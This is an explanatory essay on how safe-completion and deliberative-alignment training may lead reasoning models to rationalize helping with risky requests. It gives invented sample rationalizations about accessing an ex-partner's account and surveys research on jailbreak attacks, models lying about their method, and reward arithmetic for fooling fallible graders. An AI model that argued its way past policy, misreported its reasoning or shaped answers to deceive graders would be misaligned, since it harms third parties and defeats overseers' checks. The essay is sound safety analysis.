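# Safe-completion training and harm-reduction rationalization in reasoning models

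## Refusals, partial help and what rationalization means

Safe-completion training teaches a language model how to respond to requests that could lead to harm. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, replacing refusal training, which had taught earlier models either to answer such a request in full or to decline it. The new method rewards a model for being helpful as long as its answer stays within OpenAI's safety policy, which encourages the model to look for useful help that the policy still permits. GPT-5 can also work as a reasoning model, which writes out a train of thought before it answers. A reasoning model rewarded in this way might learn to use its reasoning to justify help that only sounds safe.

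Developers usually build a chat model in stages. The network first goes through a long stage of learning to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then collect example requests, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, often several per request, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Training shifts the first model toward the kind of answer that scored well. Developers don't have to write the ideal answer in advance, but the model learns whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what they intended. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI's technical paper on safe-completion training, describes safety training in the same two steps, with fine-tuning to set the basic behaviour and reinforcement learning to refine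 it.

The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the reasoning models that came before GPT-5, already learned to go through written safety policies in this text before answering. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly because the text may include reasoning about answers that would break the rules. Any rationalizing by GPT-5 would therefore show up mainly in text that only OpenAI can read in full.

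### Where refusal training runs into trouble

Refusal training treats safety as a yes-or-no question about the request. If the request looks harmful, the model declines, typically with a stock apology; otherwise it answers in full. This works quite well for blatant cases but badly when the wording doesn't make the user's intent clear. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two requests to o3, a refusal-trained model, for the same electrical figures needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge.

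A dual-use request is one whose intent is unclear and whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's summary for general readers, associates these requests especially with biology and cybersecurity. The danger often depends on the level of detail. A general explanation may be harmless even when a full procedure is not, but a model that can only comply or refuse cannot give the explanation without the procedure.

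A cautious developer can make a model refuse more requests. The drawback is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Researchers often measure over-refusal by counting refusals on the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used XSTest with an automatic grader that judges refusal and harm separately. In the baseline condition, the grader marked only 62% of the non-refusing answers to unsafe prompts as harmful, so an answer that does not refuse is not necessarily harmful. The grader also had no category for partial compliance, which is the kind of answer that safe-completion training encourages.

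Some over-refusal seems to come from the form of the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models whose safety examples contained a refusal statement, a rationale, or both. Across four model families, the models trained with only rationales answered substantially more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while compliance with harmful requests stayed low overall. Telling the models to think step by step before answering did not eliminate the difference.

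Such findings have led some researchers away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, on the view that refusal-centred safety can be shallow and brittle. Safe-completion training is part of this work. It is output-centric, meaning it judges safety much more by the answer's content than by the request's apparent intent.

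### Harm-reduction rationalization

Harm-reduction rationalization is reasoning that recognizes a request as risky and then justifies giving help that the policy forbids, on the ground that some help is safer, or less bad, than refusing. The definition excludes cases where the model never notices the risk, which are mistakes, and cases where it notices the risk and gives help that the policy allows.

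The word "rationalization" also implies that the model is arguing toward a conclusion it was already inclined to reach, which is how *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) defines motivated reasoning. Harm-reduction rationalization is one variety of motivated reasoning. Honest deliberation can look much the same, but according to the labelling guide in *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it might still have ended in refusal, whereas rationalization starts from compliance and works backward. A single chain of thought will often not settle which of the two it is, but comparing many chains from models trained differently can at least show whether the training makes such arguments more common.

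The usual forms are easy to recognize. Suppose a user says he wants to read his ex-partner's private messages and asks how to get into her account. The reasoning below is invented.

- "They will do it anyway." The model writes: "This is someone else's account, so I shouldn't help. But he is clearly going to try, and a clumsy attempt could lock her out for good. It is safer if I guide him."
- "I will keep it high-level." The model writes: "Step-by-step instructions are off limits. An outline of how people usually do this isn't instructions, so I can give the outline." The outline then lists the stages in working order.
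- "A warning makes it acceptable." The model writes: "If I open by saying that this is illegal without her consent, the answer is responsible." The rest of the answer is what it would have been without the warning.

Studies that count such arguments define them differently. Khursheed and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning before each harmful answer and attach labels. Two of these match the forms above: promising only a general answer, and offering a disclaimer as what makes the answer acceptable. The disclaimer label applies only when the reasoning gives the warning as the reason the model may answer. Kakkar and colleagues use the label "performative safety" for any disclaimer that accompanies harmful content, whether or not the model uses it to justify answering. They have other labels for overriding a refusal that the model knows it should give, recasting the request as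 permissible, and assigning the user a benign motive. Neither scheme has a separate label for "they will do it anyway", which would probably fall under "other" in Khursheed and colleagues' scheme. The existing counts therefore provide little information about this argument, though it is the form closest to harm reduction proper.

Harm reduction is a public-health practice. *What is Harm Reduction?*, by Harm Reduction International (HRI), defines it as policies, programmes and practices that aim to minimise the negative effects of drug use, drug policies and drug laws. Examples are sterile syringes, overdose reversal and information on safer use; 93 countries have needle and syringe programmes. The practice accepts that some people will go on using drugs, so the premise "they will do it anyway" cannot by itself be the mark of a rationalization. In public health, evidence that the services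 keep people alive and prevent the spread of HIV and hepatitis supports the premise, and HRI lists evidence among its principles. A model that reasons its way to helping with the ex-partner's account has only a guess about one stranger, and the harm would fall on someone who never chose the risk.

When a chatbot tells a person who uses drugs how to lower the chance of an overdose, and the policy allows that advice, this is legitimate harm reduction. If the policy forbids advice that would lower harm, a model that argues its way to giving it is still rationalizing under the definition used here. The definition takes the policy as given, though the policy may not always be a good one.

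"I will keep it high-level" is also hard to interpret, because it is sometimes correct. Under the policy for illicit behaviour that Yuan and colleagues describe, GPT-5 is allowed to give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but no details a thief could act on. A model that writes the sentence in its chain of thought may therefore be following the rule faithfully or making an excuse for breaking it. To tell which, one has to check whether the answer stayed general.

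Stated intent can also matter in an output-centric scheme. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user says he wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosive. The model should decline, and OpenAI marks as a violation an answer that refuses to help with the bomb but then gives the volume as general geometry. If the user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with no sign of wanting to build one, the model should give the formula. OpenAI also tells its models not to let moral or logical arguments in a conversation change how they interpret higher-level rules, such as a user's claim that thousands will die unless the model complies. This also applies to arguments in the model's own previous messages. Harm-reduction rationalization is an argument of this type that the model itself produces.

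### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about safe-completion training runs together three claims that need different evidence.

1. The training teaches models to look for an allowed helpful answer.
2. Answers that models find this way often cross the safety line.
3. The training makes models argue their way past policy more than refusal training does.

Claim 1 is true by design. The reward for GPT-5 multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so the highest-reward answer is the most helpful one that the policy permits. A refusal that includes an explanation and useful alternatives also counts as helpful, so this answer need not be partial compliance.

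Claim 2 is empirical, and testing it requires grading partial answers separately. An overall safety rate mixes them with refusals and full answers to innocent questions, so a model could look very safe on average even if many of its partial answers were unsafe. It also matters whether answers are graded on breaking a written policy or on helping someone do harm, since an answer can do either without the other. The word "often" in the claim also needs a comparison, most naturally with a refusal-trained model given the same requests.

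Claim 3 is about reasoning, so grades of answers can neither confirm nor refute it. Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 sentences of reasoning from four open-weight models, taken from 1,018 cases in which a model had fully or partly complied with a harmful request. In about 70% of the cases where the reasoning reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor a justification. These models had weak safety training, and GPT-5 may well behave differently. Still, if safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, that would not show that they had first justified doing so in their reasoning.

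A safer-looking answer can also follow worse reasoning. Two models received different safety verdicts on seven requests in the same collection. On two of the seven, the model with the better verdict had the larger share of harmful reasoning steps, in one case 62.5% against 41.7%. Seven requests are far too few to estimate how common this is.

Claim 3 therefore needs a comparison of the reasoning itself, between models that differ only in their safety training. Such a comparison would probably be informative, because the reasoning helps to cause the decision to refuse or comply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) held the chain of thought fixed in four open-source models and found that the final outcome then varied much less.

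Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The only intended difference was that one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The pair would suit a comparison of chains of thought, but the researchers graded the models' answers and published no such comparison.

Anyone making that comparison would have to choose whether to count rationalizations as a share of policy violations or of all requests. Suppose a refusal-trained model breaks policy on 30 of 100 risky requests and argues for an exception in 15 of those cases, while a safe-completion version of the same model breaks policy on 10 and argues for an exception in 9. The safe-completion model rationalizes in a larger share of its violations (90% against 50%) but less often overall (9 times against 15). Both figures are useful, but only the overall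 count directly measures whether the training produces more rationalization.

The comparison with the matched refusal-trained model is necessary because models can reason past their own safety training without safe-completion training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports this in models whose additional training consisted of harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics. A few striking examples from GPT-5's chain of thought would therefore not show whether the safe-completion reward caused them.

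## Deliberative alignment: how o1 and o3 were trained to reason over policy text

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI built safe-completion training on deliberative alignment, the method the company used for o1 and o3. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described that method in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to reason about that text before it answers. If GPT-5 has a habit of arguing about policy, the habit may have begun with deliberative alignment, before OpenAI changed the reward for safe-completion training.

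OpenAI's summary of the method, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), attributes many safety failures to two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, even in hard cases, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples because they were not shown the rules themselves. According to OpenAI, this second problem also applied to Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that uses its written principles only to produce training labels.

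### From policy text to reasoning

A safety specification, or spec, is OpenAI's written policy for one category of content. Training takes five steps, starting from a reasoning model that was trained only to be helpful, without any safety data, and that will comply with dangerous requests.

1. OpenAI takes prompts that each carry a safety category, such as violence or sexual content. It inserts the spec for that category into the system prompt, the text a chat model receives ahead of the user's message.
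2. The helpful-only model writes a chain of thought and an answer. With the spec in its prompt, it refers to the spec as it reasons.
3. A judge model that also has the spec scores each example, and OpenAI drops the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the spec from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the user's prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The model now has to reason about a policy it cannot look up, so it learns what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
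5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts and the judge scores its answers against the spec.

People write the specs, but models write all the reasoning and answers used in training.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, so that the police can't find him, and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text and reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police makes this a request to facilitate wrongdoing, which the policy forbids. It then gives a one-line refusal.

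### What the judge sees

The judge sees the model's reasoning when it selects examples for fine-tuning. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, explains that in reinforcement learning the judge sees only the prompt and the final answer. The chain of thought is left unscored at this stage because a model penalised for bad thoughts may stop writing them down and still act on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a teacher who graded pupils' written reflections on their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out primary sources when they had used Wikipedia.

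Training still shapes the reasoning indirectly, because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever reasoning tends to produce them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists such indirect pressure among the reasons why readable, honest reasoning may not last. OpenAI gave its models no direct incentive to hide a bad argument, such as a rationalization, and no direct penalty for making one, so a chain of thought that misreads the spec but ends in an acceptable answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

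Halstead and Westover argue in a blog post that hiding the reasoning from the judge also rewards a model for lying about how it reached its answer. They asked o1 and o1-preview to work through code exactly as written, for example by factoring a seven-digit number by trying every possible divisor, and then to report whether they had skipped any steps. The comparison is useful because, according to the post, OpenAI left the reinforcement-learning stage out of o1-preview's deliberative alignment. Across five versions of the prompt, with about 30 runs each, o1 lied 123 times and o1-preview 61 times according to their table, and o1 lied more often in every version. The percentages in the post's text (27% and 6.7%) don't match the table, so the size of the gap is uncertain. o1 may also have had other training that o1-preview lacked. Because the test covers only honesty about method, it shows at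 most that a judge that sees only answers can miss misconduct in the reasoning.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic measurement in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, grading reasoning and answers separately for five open-weight models. On the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, the two grades disagreed in 26% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from (trained on the outputs of) the larger DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, they never disagreed on StrongREJECT but did in 5.8% of cases on a second set of harmful requests. The more common mismatch was unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Zhou and colleagues blame rewards based only on the answer, but the five models also differ in many other ways.

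Their measure would also miss most harmful rationalizations. If a model's reasoning identifies a request as dangerous but justifies helping anyway, and the model then helps, the reasoning and the answer are both unsafe, so the two grades agree.

### OpenAI's results in 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests used StrongREJECT requests combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, and the safe prompts in XSTest. o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests, so its extra safety did not come from over-refusal. Astral Codex Ten put o1's benchmark score at about 95% and noted that even refusals in ordinary chat were therefore not fully solved.

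OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes further tests, including a harder set of refusal prompts and the most toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. An automatic grader checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy and whether the model had complied with benign requests. Neither check measured how much a safe answer to a risky request helped the user, which safe-completion training was later designed to improve.

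GPT-4o differs from o1 in far more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much deliberative alignment contributed. Guan and colleagues therefore ran ablations, leaving out parts of the training to see what changed. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning on the reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely, and reinforcement learning then refined this reasoning. Most of the habit of consulting policy thus seems to come from fine-tuning.

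Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks to work on models that did not reason about policy. Attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

### Later tests on open models

OpenAI released neither its specs nor its training data, so outside researchers had to build their own. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. They wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 reason over the relevant policy for each instruction. GPT-4o then scored the results on safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to a balanced set of 1,000.

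Fine-tuning on this small set, with no reinforcement learning, raised the average safety score of five distilled DeepSeek models by 40 percentage points and lowered their general reasoning score by 1.1 points. A seven-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 45.4% to 93.3%. The first stage of deliberative alignment evidently improves safety a lot by itself, at least for models that start with weak safety training, though none of the four benchmarks in the safety average measured over-refusal. Reinforcement learning may improve safety further. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that its reinforcement-learning method produced models that were safer and reasoned better than models fine-tuned on STAR-1 or two similar datasets.

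Some unsafe behaviour remains after the training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers for six smaller models that did not previously reason. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a model had failed on a single try, more than half of its answers were safe. They also compared the trained model's internal state after each answer with that of the same model before training. The two states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers reflect behaviour from the original model that the training had not fully changed.

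Choosing the answer whose internal state least resembled the original model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It still cut them by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, which indicates that this second stage had not removed the old behaviour. However, the selection lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11%. It is unclear how far the finding extends to o1, because these student models were small and learned to reason from a different model, whereas OpenAI generated o1's training examples with a reasoning model of the same kind as the one it was training.

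Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They fine-tuned two open models on 500 prompts in three ways: with bare refusals, with reasoning over detailed rules in the style of OpenAI's specs, and with reasoning over a short rule and example cases. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the harmful request, and PAP, which misrepresents the request persuasively. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

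| Fine-tuning | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning over detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning over a short rule and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Reasoning over detailed rules did worse than bare refusals in all four comparisons, and much worse for Deepthought-8B, which is itself a reasoning model. Bare refusals also made the models refuse many more harmless requests, as they usually do. The training used only five hundred examples and no reinforcement learning, so it was a limited replication of OpenAI's method, and the table is weak evidence about how robust o1 was. It does show that reasoning over policy can do worse than refusing by reflex on disguised requests, where one might expect reasoning to help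 most.

Other ways of teaching models a policy look better. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trained three open models directly from policy text. This lowered the success of difficult jailbreaks by up to 46% and caused less over-refusal than competing training methods.

### Does learning the rules teach a model to argue around them?

To apply a rule, a model has to decide which cases it covers, and it can use the same skill to make excuses. "I will keep it high-level" is a plausible excuse only for a model that knows its policy treats overviews and instructions differently. A model trained on bare refusals has fewer such distinctions to use. In the ROT13 example, o1 observed that running the site might be legal. It still refused, but a model more inclined to help could have used that observation as an excuse to comply.

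Zvi worries more broadly that OpenAI is teaching models to avoid technically breaking rules written in English. Zvi compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This works if the person already shares the manual's purpose, but if not, Zvi thinks the extra deliberation could plausibly make things a lot worse.

The training data can also contain bad arguments. Jin and colleagues inspected their examples of reasoning over cases and found some in which flawed reasoning led to compliance with a harmful request. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate these examples along with the good ones. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a closely related failure, in which a model recognises that a request is highly risky but answers it anyway with a warning attached. However, a model can fail this way without having learned a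 policy.

Jin and colleagues also put detailed safety rules in the prompts of untrained models and told the models to cite the relevant rules before deciding. Under PAIR attacks, the success rate rose from 44% to 78% against LLaMA-3-8B and from 34% to 59% against the larger LLaMA-3-70B. Replacing the detailed rules with a short rule and example cases gave 72% and 55%, so most of the rise cannot come from the detail of the rules. For Deepthought-8B, the detailed rules cut the rate from 84% to 56%. Jin and colleagues think that a long list of hazards draws a model's attention away from hazards not on the list. They graded only final answers, so their results can't show whether the models overlooked hazards in this way or used the rules as an excuse to comply.

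Pathmanathan and Huang's results also count somewhat against the worry. If unsafe answers come from behavior the model had before it studied any policy, the policy reasoning did not create them. It could still have made them look justified, since the unsafe answers Pathmanathan and Huang inspected showed signs of the reasoning the models had learned.

Defenders of the method reply that explicit reasoning catches disguised requests that a model trained to refuse reflexively would miss. For example, o1 decoded the ROT13 request and judged its content, whereas a model reacting only to the surface of the message would have seen scrambled letters. Zvi, despite the worry about rule-following, agrees that most jailbreaks seen in practice would fail against a model that examined the message and considered whether it looked like an attack. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* supports the defenders'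 claim with an experiment in which models trained on direct refusals relied on superficial shortcuts, while models trained to reason from safety guidelines handled unfamiliar attacks better.

The reply holds only if the model considers the policy. Yuan and colleagues published excerpts from o3's reasoning about the two pyrotechnics requests. For the bluntly worded one, o3 wrote that the policy disallowed instructions for weapons and that it had to refuse. In the excerpt for the one phrased as an engineering exercise, o3 immediately starts planning the calculations and never mentions policy. This is only one pair of requests, but here the disguise worked by keeping o3 from considering the policy. o3 did not rationalize either, because it showed no sign of having noticed a risk.

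Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reason to doubt both sides' assumption that the written reasoning strongly affects whether a model refuses. In four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. Turning the reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. It made gpt-oss-20b more cautious and the other three more compliant.

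This is compatible with Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi's finding that holding the whole chain of thought fixed makes the outcome much more stable. The opening of the chain may largely determine the outcome, and the rest may largely justify a decision already made, which is how Ri and colleagues interpret it. If so, a model's discussion of policy is often rationalization in the ordinary sense, even when it refuses correctly. OpenAI's larger models may deliberate more. Zvi notes that o1 resisted jailbreaks somewhat better when it had more time to think, while Ri and colleagues found that forcing their models to think longer made no difference.

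The evidence favors the reply for encoded requests and other disguises that a model can remove before consulting the policy. For persuasive rewording, the evidence is mixed, and Jin and colleagues' results go against the reply. It remains plausible that learning rules teaches models to argue around them, but no one has tested this by comparing the reasoning of models trained on a policy with that of otherwise identical models that weren't. Experiments that reward models for breaking a rule come closer, since some models then interpret the rule more narrowly, but the reward gives them a reason to do so.

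### What safe-completion training kept and what it changed

Safe-completion training keeps deliberative alignment's fine-tuning stage nearly intact. Yuan and colleagues again put the spec in the prompt, had a reasoning model write the reasoning and the answer, used a judge to discard unsafe answers, and trained on the original prompt without the spec. The instruction accompanying the spec had told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and they added a third option of giving restricted, high-level help. OpenAI had already written in December 2024 that deliberative alignment let it draw finer boundaries between compliance, refusal and "safe completion".

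The larger change is in reinforcement learning. The old reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so a partial answer to a prompt that called for refusal would presumably have counted as a failure, however carefully the model had argued for it. The new reward depends on how safe and how helpful the answer is, so partial help can score well. A model that has learned to reason about exceptions in a policy can now get a higher reward by finding one. The judges still see only the prompt and the final answer, so the reward does not depend on how the model reached that answer.

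## Safe-completion training: how GPT-5 was rewarded

Safe-completion training teaches a model that already knows a safety policy how to respond to requests near the policy's limits. Fine-tuning gives the model a few ways to respond, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which one scores best on a given request. OpenAI used the method for all GPT-5 models, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That includes the fast chat models, but only the reasoning models write a long chain of thought in which they could rationalize.

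### Three kinds of answer

For fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues taught the model to choose one of three response modes:

1. A direct answer deals with the request in full. It is for requests that are purely harmless and pose no material risk.
2. A safe completion gives high-level guidance without operational detail. It is for content that the policy restricts but does not forbid outright.
3. A refusal with redirection politely declines, briefly explains why and suggests constructive alternatives. It is for requests that the model cannot safely meet even in part.

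In the training example OpenAI published, a user asks whether it would work to pay for some gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. In its chain of thought, the model identifies this as a request for highly actionable help with theft, which the policy forbids, and plans to mention the consequences. It then declines, warns that this is illegal and recommends saving up for a pair. The alternative is of little use to the user, but the example shows that OpenAI wanted the model to find the rule first and then work out what help it could still offer.

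The term "safe completion" has since gained a broader meaning. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "safe completion rate" is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break policy. A flat refusal counts toward that rate, so a model can have a high rate while giving little partial help.

### A new threshold for harm

OpenAI also rewrote the policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them. Yuan and colleagues think this rule was reasonable for early models such as the first GPT-4, which did not reason before answering, but makes poor use of newer ones.

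A response crosses the new threshold, called meaningful facilitation, if it materially lowers the barrier to a harmful act, whether through procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data or ideas. The model may give general help but not highly actionable or targeted help. Requests close to the threshold are "allowed (with restrictions)", and the model may answer them with a high-level summary or general best practices. The overview of car thieves' methods belongs in this category.

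The old rule was crude, but a grader could apply it mostly by reading the text. The new threshold leaves more room for both good judgment and excuses, because whether an answer materially lowers a barrier also depends on what the user already knows and could find elsewhere. A model could argue that the details are in any textbook, so giving them changes nothing. This argument resembles "they will do it anyway", and it is sometimes correct. The policy allows overviews of *commonly known* methods, which suggests that OpenAI also considers public knowledge relevant.

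OpenAI was still using the threshold a year later, when it scored answers in the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) by whether they meaningfully facilitated harm.

The rule of judging only the output has one large exception. If a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, for instance by saying they want to blow up a building, the model should courteously refuse, even if the information is high-level and the policy would otherwise allow it.

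Examples in the *Model Spec* show how fine these distinctions get. When a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger amount, OpenAI (2025) approves a one-line refusal, noting that a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent. When a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, the approved answer declines but offers an account of how engineers in safe fields such as robotics think about activating a spherical device remotely. OpenAI regards this as a redirection that avoids harmful detail, but a sceptic could fairly call it a diluted answer to the original question. If OpenAI's own approved answer can be read both ways, its graders will probably face many cases that can too.

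### The fireworks request

Yuan and colleagues use the pyrotechnics request to show the change they intended. The user might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building a bomb. o3 treated the request as harmless and answered it in full.

GPT-5 received the same prompt. In the published excerpt from its chain of thought, it notes that the calculations could help someone build or operate an explosive device, classes them as highly actionable, and decides to leave out the specific figures. In its answer, it explains why and advises anyone planning a permitted display to follow the fire-safety standards, work under a licensed pyrotechnician, and get ignition data from the manufacturer. It also offers to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

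GPT-5 did not have to determine who was asking, because the answer is meant to be acceptable for any of these users. In the excerpt, the model identifies the risk and withholds what the policy restricts, without rationalizing.

GPT-5 writes in its reasoning that it must refuse, and its answer is a refusal with generous redirection, which is less of a compromise than the name "safe completion" suggests. The circuit template comes closest to partial help, since the user could fill in the manufacturer's figures. The example is a single prompt that the method's developers picked. The comparison with o3 also does not isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI changed the policy along with it and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

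### Helpfulness times safety

In reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues used a reward model with two parts. One gives each answer a safety score, s, between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations of low severity fall in between. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, also between 0 and 1. The reward, r, is their product:

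r = h × s

The helpfulness score covers both direct and indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's underlying goals and well-being, by offering relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. An answer gets a high score if it does well on either. Both parts of the reward model receive the user's prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought.

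The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. They are not OpenAI's scores.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forbidden answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| High-level answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Slightly too detailed answer | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a serious violation gets a low reward however helpful it is. Adding the scores would be riskier, because the full forbidden answer would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, and weighting helpfulness slightly more would then put the forbidden answer ahead. Earlier methods that Yuan and colleagues discuss either mixed or reweighted separate signals for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI, or limited how much harm was allowed.

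A bare refusal earns very little in the table, so the reward strongly favors offering some help. It is less certain that the reward favors partial answers over refusals with alternatives, because the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 is an assumption and may not exist. When Yuan and colleagues graded their finished models on a four-point helpfulness scale, a partial answer and a set of concrete, suitable alternatives both counted as a 3. If the reward model scores responses similarly, a refusal with good alternatives can earn as much as a good partial answer.

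### When a mild violation scores best

In the table, the slightly too detailed answer scores higher than the best answer that obeys the policy. More generally, a violation scores higher than a safe answer when the violation's safety score exceeds the safe answer's helpfulness divided by the violation's helpfulness. Here that threshold is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. If the more detailed version keeps scoring higher, training will shift the model toward it, even if the model has no representation of this arithmetic.

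The incentive to violate the policy is strongest where the policy allows least. If the best permitted response is a refusal with alternatives that earns a reward of 0.5, a violation with a helpfulness of 0.95 needs a safety score of only about 0.53 to earn more. If the policy permits an overview that gives the user most of what they want and earns 0.9, the same violation needs a safety score of about 0.95. Rewarding indirect help generously therefore makes the scheme safer, because it raises the reward that a violation has to exceed.

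OpenAI has not published how it calibrates s. If the slightly too detailed answer got 0.6 for safety instead of 0.8, its reward would be 0.57, lower than the high-level answer's. The comparison therefore depends on where minor violations tend to fall on the scale, which OpenAI's evaluations of the finished models don't show. A grading model and human reviewers rated the harmfulness of answers on four-level scales, but they did not use the policy that the reward model applies when it sets s.

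OpenAI could have removed the incentive by giving every violation a reward of zero. But then a small slip would be penalized as heavily as a complete set of instructions, and a model that was going to violate the policy anyway would have no incentive to withhold any details. Yuan and colleagues wanted the penalty to grow with the severity of the violation. Under their design, some violations still increase the reward, but only those that the reward model rates as mild. Arguing for one of these is still harm-reduction rationalization, but the least dangerous kind.

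### When the grader is wrong

Mistakes by the grader could do more damage. If an answer gives the whole forbidden procedure except for a couple of obvious steps, but is framed as an overview, the safety model might classify it as high-level. The reward would then be 1.0 × 1 = 1, higher than any in the table.

Occasional grading mistakes would not be enough to teach a model this trick. If the grader missed 20% of such answers and gave the rest zero, these answers would earn 0.2 on average, far less than an honest overview. They would earn more than the overview only if the grader missed more than 70% of them.

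But graders don't make their mistakes at random. A certain tone, layout or disclaimer might fool a grader nine times out of ten even if its overall accuracy is high. Answers in that style would earn 0.9 on average, and reinforcement learning is well suited to finding them, since the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that models may learn to trick fallible graders even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty. The warning appears in a discussion of deception, such as false claims to have finished a task, and does not refer to the safe-completion reward.

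How good OpenAI's graders are at this job is unknown, but there is some indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and classifies content under it. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives its F1 scores on two public sets of moderation examples as 82.8% and 81.3%. (F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.)

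For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a similar model as the second stage of a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. On deliberately difficult test sets, the whole monitor flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

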